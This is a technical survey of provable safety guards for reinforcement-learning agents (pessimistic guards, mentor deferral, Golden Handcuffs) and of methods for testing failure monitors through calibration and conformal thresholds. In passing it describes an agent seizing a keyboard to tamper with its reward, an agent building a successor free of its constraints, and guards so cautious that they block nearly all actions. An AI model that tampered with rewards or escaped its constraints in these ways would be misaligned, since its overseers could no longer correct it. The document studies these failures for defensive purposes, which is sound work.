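Bengio and colleagues tested their guards on an agent that repeatedly chooses among ten slot machines. Each machine has ten visible yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features raise the payout. The agent starts with equal weights on all 1,024 possible lists and learns from the payouts. If a payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the agent's reward conflicts with its safety. An episode lasts at most 25 plays.

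They ran 10,000 episodes for each combination of guard and limit. A guard that used the mean chance of harm prevented all deaths when the limit was low, but allowed frequent deaths when it was higher. With α close to 0, the guard for the general case blocked almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, it performed much like the guard that used the mean, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward. The guard for independent data was about as cautious as the general one with a low α, although its assumptions did not hold here.

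The experiment therefore doesn't show that the worst plausible theory is a better basis for blocking actions than the mean. The theorem probably also didn't cover the settings that did about as well as the mean. Each list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the bound is guaranteed to hold 95% of the time only if α is below about 0.00005, and above about 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. The bound held far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true chance of harm of 0.5, a guard with a large α usually underestimated the danger, so the overall success rate came mostly from less dangerous actions.

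### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, also use the worst plausible case, but apply it to rewards, and their agent can defer to a mentor. Their setting is very general, since what happens next may depend on the agent's entire history and the agent may never see the same state twice. The agent keeps weights on a list of world models that includes the true one. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

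At each step, the agent collects world models from the most plausible downwards until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that sets its pessimism. It then chooses the policy whose lowest value across those models is highest:

π = argmax_π min_ν V(π, ν)

V(π, ν) is the expected discounted return of policy π in model ν. If two models have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, an agent with β = 0.8 considers only the first, while an agent with β = 0.95 considers both.

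To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It lets the mentor act if the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every policy has a worst-case value of 0.

The safety theorem concerns any event E that a program can recognise from the record of observations, rewards and actions, such as "the robot has just driven off the landing". The program must be fast enough to fit within the limits the designers set for the agent's world models. The theorem is that, with at least the following probability, the agent never causes E for the first time:

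1 − (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

Therefore, if E ever happens, the mentor chose the action that first caused it. The term w(μ_E) is the prior weight of μ_E, a world model that Cohen and Hutter construct for the proof. It matches the true world until E happens, after which every reward is 0. Until then, the two make identical predictions, so any evidence against μ_E is equally evidence against the true model. The true model's weight rarely falls far, for the same reason as in the proof by Bengio and colleagues, so μ_E rarely loses much weight either. If β is close enough to 1, the agent keeps μ_E among the models it considers, and any policy that would cause E at the next step has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then chooses another policy or defers.

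The designers don't have to tell this agent that falling is bad, or even describe a fall. They need only an upper limit on how hard the event is to recognise. However, β must be very high. If w(μ_E) is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest that the mentor could choose every action for an initial period, which would raise the weight of the true model. This would not raise the weight of μ_E relative to the true model, though, because the two would still make the same predictions.

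They also prove that the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, while the probability of deferring approaches 0. Neither result includes a rate of convergence. The agent can do better than its mentor. For example, if the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns 1 but tails only 0.5, the agent picks heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever its β.

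Cohen's motive is clearer in a forum post with the same title as the paper, where michaelcohen (2020) imagines an agent with two explanations for its rewards. The rewards reflect either how satisfied its operators are or which keys someone presses on a certain computer. An agent that believed only the second explanation might seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that also considers the first would expect this to displease the operators, so the worst-case value of doing so would be low. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about a recorder that logs harm. As long as the recorder works, "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" fit the data equally well, so a cautious guard keeps both theories and can block the first attempt to tamper with the recorder.

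The theorem covers only actions that cause E immediately. Taking an action that will eventually lead to E is also an event, but michaelcohen warns that this event may be much harder to compute than E. For example, a guarantee against damage to the gas turbine that Hans and colleagues describe would not by itself rule out an earlier action that made the damage unavoidable.

### Golden Handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) obtain a similar result with a simpler agent. It maximises its ordinary expected return across all environments that a computer program can describe, giving shorter programs more weight. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers rewards as low as −L possible. The title refers to the agent's position after a long run of good rewards, when trying anything new could gain it little and lose it a great deal.

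Whenever the agent's expected value drops to −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action. If q is the agent's probability that every reward from now on will be −L, its value satisfies:

V ≤ 1 − (L + 1)q

A mentor therefore takes over whenever q is at least 2/(L + 1). With L = 199, a probability of 1% is enough.

New events raise q because some of the programs behave like the known world until a certain condition holds and then give a reward of −L forever. The simpler the condition, the shorter the program can be, and the more weight it has. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises event E. The theorem is:

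if L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C), the agent's own policy never triggers E before a mentor has

C is a constant that doesn't depend on the event. Each additional 10 bits in the description of E multiplies the required L by about 1,000.

This guarantee holds for every possible history, whereas Cohen and Hutter's can fail with a small probability. The safety proof doesn't use the true environment, so the agent is safe in this sense even if none of its models is true. The protection also continues after a mentor first triggers E. The agent's own policy can trigger E for the nth time only if n log²(n + 1) is greater than L × 2^(−K(E) − C), so the mentors may have to trigger it many times first.

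To learn from the mentors, the agent also gives them control with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, for stretches that slowly grow longer. Ebtekar and Cohen use this to prove that the agent rarely does much worse than its best mentor. The expected number of steps on which it falls short by a given margin grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), where T is the total number of steps and ε can be any small positive number. For a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000, although the full bound includes large constants.

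The performance proof does need the true environment to have some prior weight w. The expected number of steps on which a mentor takes over for safety is at most:

(L / (1 − γ)) × ln(1/w)

This number is finite, so such interventions become rare, but the limit on it can be very large. With γ = 0.99, L = 1,000,000 and an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the limit is about 70 billion steps. The true number may be much lower, but the limit rises in proportion to L, and designers need a large L to guard against complex events.

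### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can recognise similar states. Each state is a point in n-dimensional space, and the agent observes it exactly. The agent never sees its rewards and can't restart after a mistake, but at any step it can ask a mentor what to do.

The agent uses an ordinary learning algorithm to predict the mentor's action. Before acting on a prediction, it searches the earlier states where it asked the mentor because the state was unfamiliar, and finds the nearest one where the mentor chose the predicted action. If that state is more than ε away, the agent asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do. Otherwise it takes the predicted action. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions.

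García and Fernández use a similar distance rule, but Plaut and colleagues add a premise that links distance to harm. They call it local generalization. Let m(s) be the mentor's action in state s, and let safe(s, a) be the probability that action a in state s avoids catastrophe at that step. For some constant c:

|safe(s, m(s)) − safe(s, m(s′))| ≤ c × distance(s, s′)

Copying the mentor's action from a state within ε therefore adds at most cε to the chance of catastrophe. The learning algorithm limits the number of wrong predictions the agent makes, so the total extra risk is at most cε times that number. Asking for help also makes nearby states familiar for that action, which limits how often the agent needs to ask. If ε shrinks at the right rate as the number of steps T grows, the total extra risk approaches 0.

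An agent that follows the mentor this closely also reaches nearly the same states, so it earns nearly as much reward. The final theorem is that both the regret and the number of requests for help grow at most in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

apart from logarithmic and other factors. Regret here means the difference between the mentor's total reward and the agent's. The proof also requires that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn from examples.

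For a million steps and one dimension, the expression comes to about 32,000. With ten dimensions it is about 530,000, more than half of the steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the expression grows only slightly more slowly than T when n is large, and they suggest starting the agent with recorded data so that it asks less often.

Plaut and colleagues use a stricter measure of regret than the measures in the proofs by Cohen and Hutter and by Ebtekar and Cohen. They start the agent and the mentor in the same state and let each run separately, so if the agent enters Hell on its first move, its regret includes the reward lost on nearly every later step. The other two proofs compare the agent with what a mentor could achieve from the agent's current position. Once the agent is in Hell, the mentor could do no better from there, so the agent's shortfall is zero.

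### Comparing the premises

| Result | Prior weight for the true world | Safe mentor | Similar states behave alike | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible theory | needed | no mentor | not needed | weights for all theories, then a search for the worst |
| Pessimistic agent | needed | needed | not needed | feasible only for very simple sets of models |
| Golden Handcuffs | needed only for performance | needed | not needed | impossible to carry out exactly |
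| Asking for help | not needed, but the agent must know a class that includes the mentor's policy | needed | needed, with exact distances | possible but expensive |

The proofs for the pessimistic agent and for Golden Handcuffs show that the agent leaves new events to its mentor, not that new events are harmful. Deferring prevents harm only if the harmful events are new and the mentor would never cause them.

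The next table shows what each rule does in the six situations. Rewards are rescaled so that a safe finish earns 1 and a fall earns 0. The agent has only the models described for each situation. The guard has a limit of 0.1, and the pessimistic agent's β is high enough to include both models in New. For Golden Handcuffs, the pessimistic model in New predicts −L.

| Situation | Worst plausible theory | Pessimistic agent | Golden Handcuffs | Asking for help | True chance of harm |
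|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | allows the safe action | acts | acts | acts | 0 |
| Coin | blocks both | acts | acts | acts | 0.5 |
| New | blocks both | defers | defers | asks | 0 |
| Trap | blocks both | defers | acts | acts | 1 |
| Disguised | allows both | acts | acts | acts | 1 |
| Safe | allows both | acts | acts | acts | 0 |

All four rules call for caution in New but not in Disguised. Disguised doesn't contradict the proofs, because it either violates their premises or involves an event they don't cover.

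The proof by Bengio and colleagues doesn't apply here because it assumes that the true theory has some prior weight, and none of the agent's theories includes a fall in this state. Suppose the designers add a theory in which this state is fatal, give it a weight of 0.01, and set α to 0.005. The worst plausible chance of harm is then 1, and the guard blocks both actions. But the agent's observations are the same in Safe, so the guard blocks both actions there too.

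The theorems on the pessimistic agent and Golden Handcuffs cover only events that a program can recognise from the agent's record, up to and including its latest action. In Disguised, the agent sees a familiar state and takes an action that ended safely there before. The action has a precedent, so the theorems don't rule it out.

For Plaut and colleagues, Disguised breaks the assumption that the agent observes its state fully and measures distances exactly.

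Even a mentor could prevent the fall only by steering the agent away before it reaches Disguised. To do that, the mentor would need information that distinguishes the route to Disguised from the route to Safe. Cohen and Hutter's formal setup doesn't provide this information, because the mentor's choices depend on the same record of observations that the agent has.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that an agent cautious enough to be safe may be useless. In a comment on the post by michaelcohen, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubts that a method which ignores what people value can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other techniques. Cohen largely agrees, writing that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act, and that at a safe level of pessimism it might never do much better than a human.

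Golden Handcuffs has the same problem, because it treats good and bad novelty alike. If an achievement is beyond all of the mentors and simple enough to recognise, the agent cannot be the first to reach it. A short program can also recognise a moment from the length of the record alone, so with a large enough L the agent must hand over to a mentor at certain round-numbered moments when nothing unusual is happening. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more adventurous mentors, if formal verification can establish that they are safe. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and also suggest using a mentor to demonstrate harmless behaviour.

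Mentors can cause harm themselves, like the poor baselines in García and Fernández's helicopter task. Cohen and Hutter's theorem stops protecting against an event once the mentor has caused it, and Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent is nearly as safe as its mentor. Cohen and Hutter reply that people may trust a mentor not to wander into a complex failure even if the mentor would not recognise the steps leading to it. A mentor only needs to know one safe action, unlike an overseer, who must recognise bad actions to block them.

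A mentor who is safe when acting alone may not be safe after taking over from the agent. For example, a mentor who would never drive onto an icy road may have to take over when the agent is already on one. Ebtekar and Cohen accept that researchers need to study whether mentors stay safe in situations created by other policies. They also point out that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

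A third problem is that the true world may be missing from the agent's models. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a coin is fair but the agent gives weight only to two theories, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. The weights never settle, and the agent repeatedly switches between being almost certain of one wrong theory and almost certain of the other. Cohen and Hutter address this by including every computable world model, which makes it hard to leave out the true one. But the prior weights must add up to 1, so including more models generally leaves less weight for the true one. The designers then need a lower α or a β closer to 1, which makes the agent more cautious.

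Such a long list also makes the computation infeasible. Cohen and Hutter expect that better approximations for Bayesian reasoning would make their agent more practical, and Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate the weights. michaelcohen imagines an adversary that searches for a simple world model that fits the past but predicts a bad outcome from the agent's plan. He warns that any practical approximation might invalidate the safety guarantee.

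The proofs by Bengio and colleagues assume exact weights. If a network gives the pessimistic theory of the waxed strip a weight of 0.01 instead of the correct 0.1, a guard with α = 0.02 excludes that theory and calculates the chance of a fall as 0.01. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for such errors and how to stop the agent from learning to exploit them.

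## Testing whether a risk measure does what it claims

Most risk measures come with no proof, and a proof holds only where its assumptions do, so designers have to test the measures. The right test depends on what the score is supposed to mean. A predicted probability of falling should match how often the agent falls. A measure of how much the next choice matters should match how much the outcome changes when someone changes that choice. A measure of ignorance should change as the agent gets more data.

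| What the score should measure | What the tester does | What a good score does |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | runs the agent as it is and counts harmful outcomes | matches the observed frequency |
| Stakes | replaces the agent's next actions and records the change in return | rises with the loss |
| Ignorance | adds or withholds data about a situation | falls when relevant data arrive, and only then |

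### Tests for stakes and for ignorance

To test a measure of stakes, the tester has to play the same moment more than once. Grushin and colleagues did this for their held-out check by saving and reloading a game. If the simulator cannot save its state, the tester can replay the episode from the start, provided that the same actions always lead to the same result. If the environment is random but the tester can save it, the tester also has to repeat the normal run, because a single run may be lucky. The method does not work if the environment is random and the tester cannot save it. This is usually the case for a physical robot on a real landing, so tests of its stakes need a simulator.

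The result also depends on the policy used for comparison. Grushin and colleagues considered measuring the loss against the best possible policy instead of the agent's own, but finding the best policy may be intractable. In the variant of Edge where the agent has swapped its two action values, the loss from random actions is 10 − (−45) = 55 against the best policy and −55 against the agent's own. A wide range of action values would therefore correctly indicate risk if the loss is measured against the best policy, but not if it is measured against the agent's own.

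Shithil and Liu tested their measure of ignorance by checking that their critic's uncertainty fell as they added data from one region. This test is necessary but weak, because a score that shrinks with every training step would also pass. A stricter test adds a control. Designers could train one robot vacuum cleaner on recordings from the whole house, a second without the kitchen recordings, and a third with extra bedroom recordings in place of the kitchen ones. A measure of ignorance should be higher in the kitchen for the second robot than for the first. It should be no lower there for the third than for the second, unless the bedroom data is informative about the kitchen.

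A score can pass one test and fail another. A counter that falls with each visit to a state does well on the data test but gives Trap the lowest possible value. The range of action values passes the stakes test but fails as a measure of harm.

### Setting up a test for harm

Before collecting any data, the tester has to fix the harmful event, the policy and the horizon, so that every score can be compared with a definite outcome. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (2023) gives a good example, the probability that a racing car stays within the track for the next five seconds, given one image from its camera. The harmful event is leaving the track, the horizon is five seconds, and the policy is the image-based controller that drives the car.

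Other studies define failure more loosely. In the robot test by Lee and Har, a run counts as a failure if the robot has not finished after 35 rounds of planning, or if someone stops it early for safety. A robot that hesitates over a cup gets the same label as one that is about to hit something, so a detector could score well by recognising only the hesitation.

The simplest way to collect outcomes is to run the agent many times, record its risk score at a chosen moment, and note whether harm follows within the horizon. One outcome per situation is enough to check calibration, because the tester can group situations with similar scores. For more detail, the tester can branch a simulator by saving one situation and replaying it with fresh randomness. A hundred replays estimate a true 0.1 chance of harm with a standard error of 0.03. Branching can expose errors that cancel within a group. For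 example, if half the situations scored 0.1 have no danger and the other half have a 20% chance of a fall, the group looks perfectly calibrated.

Confidence intervals should treat each run, not each step, as one observation, because steps within a run are not independent. For example, a run of 300 steps that ends in a fall may contain 300 high scores, but it records only one fall.

### Ranking and calibration

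Suppose the vacuum cleaner makes 1,000 crossings of the strip beside the stairs. It falls on 60 of the 100 crossings when the floor is wet and on 90 of the 900 when the floor is damp. The first forecast in the table gives the correct probabilities, the second halves them, and the third gives the overall rate of falls for every crossing.

| Forecast | Score when wet | Score when damp | AUROC | Average calibration gap | Brier score |
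|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Halved | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.075 | 0.116 |
| Constant | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.128 |

Halving every score leaves the order of the crossings unchanged, so the AUROC, which depends only on order, stays the same. But the halved forecast predicts 75 falls instead of 150. If an operator steps in whenever the score is above 0.5, they will step in at every wet crossing under the correct forecast but never under the halved one.

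A reliability diagram shows whether forecasts of harm are calibrated. The tester groups similar forecasts, then plots each group's average forecast against the share of its cases that ended in harm. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling noise, which is larger in small groups. With 20 cases and a true chance of harm of 0.1, the observed share has a standard error of about 0.07.

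The constant forecast also lies on the diagonal, although it gives wet and damp floors the same risk. The Brier score penalises both this fault and poor calibration. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with harm counted as 1 and no harm as 0, so lower is better. In this example, the halved forecast beats the constant one because its ranking lowers the score by more than its calibration error raises it.

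Shithil and Liu's comparison of uncertainty estimates on the USB task shows that an estimate can do better than another on one metric and worse on a second. Under familiar conditions, an ensemble ranked cases much better than dropout, with an AUROC of 0.88 against 0.68. However, its calibration error was larger, at 0.38 against 0.29, and the Brier scores were almost equal, at 0.28 for the ensemble and 0.29 for dropout. The ensemble is the better starting point because a designer can often repair poor calibration by fitting a curve from scores to frequencies on separate data, as Marvi and colleagues did for their driving policy, but such a curve cannot fix scores that rank cases poorly.

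Calibration alone becomes less informative as the horizon grows. The experiments in *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* found that calibrated chances were easier to predict over long horizons than labels of "safe" or "unsafe". This makes sense because if a car really has a 60% chance of staying on the track, even a perfect forecaster that must answer yes or no will be wrong 40% of the time, while a forecast of 0.6 is correct. But a forecaster with less information about the distant future can also stay calibrated by moving its forecasts towards the average, like the constant forecast. The tester should check that long-range forecasts still rank riskier cases above safer ones.

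Calibration needs to be checked separately at each prediction horizon. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) predict safety by forecasting compressed versions of future camera images and then evaluating them. Small forecasting errors build up, so distant forecasts may look unlike anything the evaluator was trained on, and a system that is well calibrated one second ahead could be badly miscalibrated five seconds ahead. The researchers add a separate calibration step to correct for this.

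### Lead time

An alarm also has to come early enough, which depends on the time between the alarm and the last moment when an intervention could still prevent the harm. Studies of robot failures usually report the time from the start of the run to the alarm instead, which can be misleading. One of the detectors that Lee and Har compared measures how far an observation lies from clusters of familiar ones. On object tasks in changed surroundings, it raised the alarm on average only 3.57% of the way into failed runs, but its balanced accuracy was 0.508, barely better than guessing. A detector that goes off at the start of nearly every run would produce similar figures, and Lee and Har sensibly leave such cases out of their averages.

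The time it takes to compute a risk score also reduces how early it can warn of a failure. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier method that samples 256 possible plans at each step and compares them with the previous step's plans. The earlier method took 1.45 seconds per step, while their own score took 0.04 seconds or less. In nearly all the simulated settings, the earlier method raised its alarms after the average successful run would have finished.

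Many alarms in this literature detect a failure that has already begun. Xu and colleagues show alarms just as a gripper loses hold of a square block or two arms drop a hammer. For *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025), people marked when each failed run went wrong, and in simulation some alarms appear to have come before that point. In the real-robot examples, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped. An alarm that late can still keep a robot from spending an hour on a failed grasp, but it gives almost no warning if the harm is a hammer landing on someone's foot.

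### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose 1 decision in 1,000 leads to harm, and a monitor flags 5% of all decisions and catches 47% of the harmful ones, as with A3C on Beamrider. Out of 100,000 decisions, 100 are harmful and the monitor catches 47 of them. It flags 5,000 in total, so only 0.94% of its alarms are correct. A controller that makes ten decisions a second would trigger an alarm every two seconds on average, and nearly all of them would be false.

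The same monitor looks far better on a test set with more failures. In the table, only the frequency of harm varies, while the monitor's catch rate stays at 47% and its false-alarm rate on harmless decisions stays just under 5%.

| Share of decisions that are harmful | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 51% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |

Gu and colleagues collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of their real robot tasks, and Shithil and Liu set their thresholds with 50 of each. Balanced sets like these are an efficient way to measure catch rates and false-alarm rates. But the share of alarms that are correct and the predicted probabilities of failure don't carry over to a robot that rarely fails. If a score of 0.5 means a 50% chance of failure in a set where half the runs fail, the same score means a chance of about 0.1% where 1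 run in 1,000 fails.

Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much responding to each one reduces the return. In the six situations, a fall scores 110 points less than a safe finish. If 0.94% of alarms are right and intervening always prevents the fall, responding to an alarm saves about 1 point on average. Slowing the robot down for a moment, which loses 0.1 points, would therefore be worthwhile, but calling out an engineer would not.

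### How much a clean record proves

Rare harm also makes the test itself expensive. If p is the chance of harm per run, the upper bound that needs no prior comes from setting the probability of n harmless runs, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 0.05:

95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After ten runs without an accident, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of harm is 0.26. The approximation 3/n, where n is the number of runs, gives 0.3, and from about 100 runs on the two are nearly equal. García and Fernández's helicopter flew 5,000 episodes with little exploration noise and never crashed, but its average crash rate could still be as high as about 0.06% per episode. To show that the chance of harm is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without an accident, or about 47,000 if one accident occurs. At 12 seconds each, the length of a full run in Shithil and Liu's USB task, 30,000 runs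 take 100 hours, not counting the time to reset the robot.

The bound assumes independent runs under the conditions of use. Thirty thousand crossings of the same dry strip say very little about wet ones.

A record with no failures can't show how well a monitor ranks risk, because testing the ranking requires harmful cases. Lee and Har's real-robot test had 20 failures. If a detector catches ten of 20 failures, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Testers can get more failures by starting a simulator in dangerous situations, such as with the robot close to the stairs, but they must then reweight the results before checking calibration. If half the test runs start beside the stairs but only 1% do in normal use, those runs should together count for 1% of the result instead of half.

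### Outcomes that an intervention hides

Once people act on a monitor's warnings, the harms they prevent are missing from the data used to test it. If an operator in the example of 1,000 crossings carries the robot across whenever the score is above 0.5, the operator prevents all 60 falls on the wet floor. The record then contains 100 flagged crossings without a fall and 900 unflagged crossings with 90 falls. The AUROC computed from this record is 0.45, although the forecast is the correct one from the table.

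There are several remedies, each with a drawback. The tester can record the monitor's scores without acting on them, but only where falls are tolerable. Replaying each intervention in a simulator avoids real falls, but the result is only as accurate as the simulator. The operator can also ignore a random tenth of the alarms. In the example, this would leave ten wet crossings unattended and lead to about six falls, which may be acceptable for a vacuum cleaner but not for a car. Counting each of these crossings ten times then recovers the true rate.

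An easier alternative is to label every intervention as a failure, as Lee and Har do with runs that someone stopped for safety. The test then measures agreement with the person who stopped the robot. This can be informative if that person's judgement is good and they couldn't see the score. If they could see it, a high score could make them nervous enough to stop the robot, and the test would then count that score as correct.

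### When the policy or the surroundings change

A calibration result applies to the policy that produced it. If the robot later learns to brake on wet floors and falls on only 20% of wet crossings, the forecast of 0.6 will be three times the actual rate, even though neither the monitor nor the floor has changed. Shithil and Liu set their thresholds before the main training began and kept them fixed while the robot's policy went on learning. This is practical, and the method evidently still reduced unsafe events. But a threshold chosen for an unskilled robot may be wrong once the robot is fast and skilled, so designers should repeat the test after any substantial retraining.

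A change of surroundings can also spoil the ranking. Lee and Har tested two novelty detectors in 12 groups of altered simulated tasks. The one based on clusters had an AUROC of 0.948 on spatial tasks in changed surroundings, but 0.362 on long tasks with altered objects, where successful runs tended to score higher than failed ones. The AUROC of the other, which compares a trained network with a fixed random one, ranged from 0.542 to 0.968. On the real robot, with a single task and a cup of a new colour, this second detector did best of all, at 0.948. Lee and Har suggest that novelty tracks failure more closely in such a restricted setting. A good result after one change is therefore weak evidence of how a detector will do after a different one.

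### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a method for choosing an alarm threshold with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. It works with any score. In the version that Lee and Har use, the tester collects N successful runs that played no part in building the score and notes the highest score in each. To limit false alarms to a fraction α of successful runs, the threshold is the kth smallest of these N values, where:

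k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 50 runs and α = 0.05, k is 49, so the threshold is the second-highest value. With 20 runs, it is the highest. With fewer than 19 runs, k is larger than N, so no finite threshold is high enough.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. Suppose a new successful run is exchangeable with the N earlier ones, meaning that every order of the N + 1 runs is equally likely. Then the new run's score is equally likely to take any rank among them, and it exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top N + 1 − k places. With 50 earlier runs, that is 2 places out of 51, a probability of 3.9%. The argument doesn't depend on how the score is computed or distributed.

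The 5% limit holds on average over possible sets of calibration runs. With 20 runs, an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low, and the true false-alarm rate has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of exceeding 10%.

The guarantee covers only successful runs. Random scores would satisfy it and catch about 5% of failures. Gu and colleagues say that a failure can be declared with "nominal confidence" 1 − α, here 95%, when the score crosses the threshold, but that is not the probability that the run will fail. That probability depends on the catch rate and on how common failures are, and it can be below 1%, as the false-alarm table shows. Applying the same procedure to failed runs instead would limit the share of failures that the monitor misses. A 5% limit requires at least 19 failed runs, or about 19,000 runs in total if 1 in 1,000 fails.

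### Detecting failures from successes alone

Xu and colleagues use conformal prediction in FAIL-Detect, a monitor for robot arms that imitate human demonstrations. They argue that a robot can fail in too many ways to collect examples of them all, so they build the score from successful runs only. Their best score uses a network that gradually transforms an observation into random noise. The noise has a typical size for familiar observations and tends to be larger for unfamiliar ones. The score therefore measures novelty, and it predicts failure only to the extent that novelty and failure are correlated.

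The threshold at each step is the average score of successful runs at that step plus a margin, and the guarantee covers the whole run at once. Varying the threshold allows for phases of a task that always look unusual, such as grasping. Lee and Har chose a constant threshold instead because a robot in changed conditions may work more slowly, so its 50th step may not correspond to the 50th step of the calibration runs.

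Xu and colleagues tested nine scores on four simulated tasks and on two tasks with real robot arms, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. The simulated tests included a version where the camera shifts by 10 centimetres partway through. The average balanced accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robots. These figures use the best score in each setting, so a designer who had to choose one score in advance could expect somewhat lower accuracy.

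Thresholds from normal runs still worked in simulation after the camera moved, but they often failed on the real arms. When the towel started out crumpled or had an unfamiliar colour, most detectors flagged nearly everything, and in some cases almost every successful run set off an alarm. The guarantee did not cover these runs because they were not exchangeable with the calibration runs. Thresholds from successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but a robot facing a crumpled towel for the first time has no such runs. Xu and colleagues reply that many of these successes were slow and jerky, and perhaps should count as failures. That may be reasonable, but it changes the definition of failure after the test.

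### Learning from failures as well

Gu and colleagues point out that treating everything unusual as a failure is too strict for a robot that regularly gets new tasks. SAFE, their failure detector for vision-language-action models, learns from both failed and successful runs. A small network computes a failure score from the model's internal features at each step. The training labels indicate only whether each run succeeded, not when it went wrong. Gu and colleagues found that features from failing runs tend to gather in one region even when the tasks differ, so a detector trained on some tasks might work on others.

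To test this, they held out some tasks entirely, such as three of the ten in one simulated benchmark. The table gives the average AUROC across four model-benchmark combinations, based on the highest score in each run.

| Detector | Tasks seen in training | Tasks held back |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, version with memory of earlier steps | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| SAFE, version that adds up scores over time | 0.81 | 0.78 |
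| Distance to the most similar past runs (cosine) | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Distance adjusted for normal variation (Mahalanobis) | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Xu and colleagues' best score, adapted to use failures | 0.80 | 0.71 |

The five perform almost the same on familiar tasks and differ clearly only on the held-back tasks. Without the held-back tasks, the designers would have had little reason to prefer SAFE. Scores also vary widely between models, which the averages don't show. On tasks seen in training, the version with memory reached 0.93 with one model and 0.70 with another.

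The version that adds up its scores produces a total that can only grow, so it can rise above 1 and is not a probability. This can also mislead testers. If failed runs last longer than successful ones, as they do when a robot keeps trying until time runs out, they could rank as riskier partly because they are longer. Comparing totals after the same elapsed time would rule this out.

Gu and colleagues set the threshold using successful runs of familiar tasks, then apply it to new tasks. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover this step because runs of new tasks are not exchangeable with runs of old ones, so the detector's accuracy on new tasks is a useful experimental result but not a proven one. They also used the same calibration runs to help choose between versions of the detector, which strictly speaking weakens the guarantee even on familiar tasks.

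### The six situations as a minimum test set

Before running these larger tests, a designer can try a new score on the six situations, where the right answers are known. The next table assumes that the agent visits each situation equally often. The AUROC column shows how well each score ranks visits that end in a fall above other visits. The last two columns show whether the score is correct in all six situations as a measure of stakes and as a measure of ignorance.

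| Score | AUROC for harm | Stakes | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of action values | 0.36 | correct | wrong |
| Outcome spread | 0.53 | wrong | wrong |
| Model spread | 0.36 | wrong | correct |
| Agent's own estimate of harm | 0.67 | wrong | wrong |
| True chance of harm | 0.99 | wrong | wrong |

A correct measure of ignorance singles out New at first and drops to 0 after one visit there. The range and the model spread rank harm worse than random guessing because each singles out one harmless situation. Even the true chance of harm doesn't get a ranking score of 1, since nobody can predict Coin's outcome. The agent's own estimate ranks harm best among the scores an agent could compute, but its Brier score of 0.25 is slightly worse than the 0.24 of a constant forecast and much worse than the 0.04 of the true chance.

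These figures depend on the equal mix, which no real environment has, so the individual errors are more useful than the averages. A high score in Edge means that the measure is responding to stakes rather than harm, and a high score in New means that it is responding to ignorance rather than harm. A low score in Trap means that the measure misses dangers the agent knows about. A high score in Safe may mean that the measure is high everywhere. The designer needs a fresh agent for each trial of New, because the situation is no longer new after one visit.

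Small changes to the situations test the rest of the specification. If the agent starts to act at random 10% of the time, a measure of the chance of harm should rise in Edge and stay the same elsewhere. If a ten-step corridor leads to Trap with no way out, the score at the entrance should be 1. A discounted safety critic fails this test. If the corridor begins with a fork and the agent is about to take the wrong branch, the alarm has to go off at the fork, because the agent can't avoid Trap after that.

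Disguised cases belong in the test set even though the agent's sensors cannot distinguish them from Safe ones. The agent still falls in these cases, so a published catch rate that leaves them out is too high.
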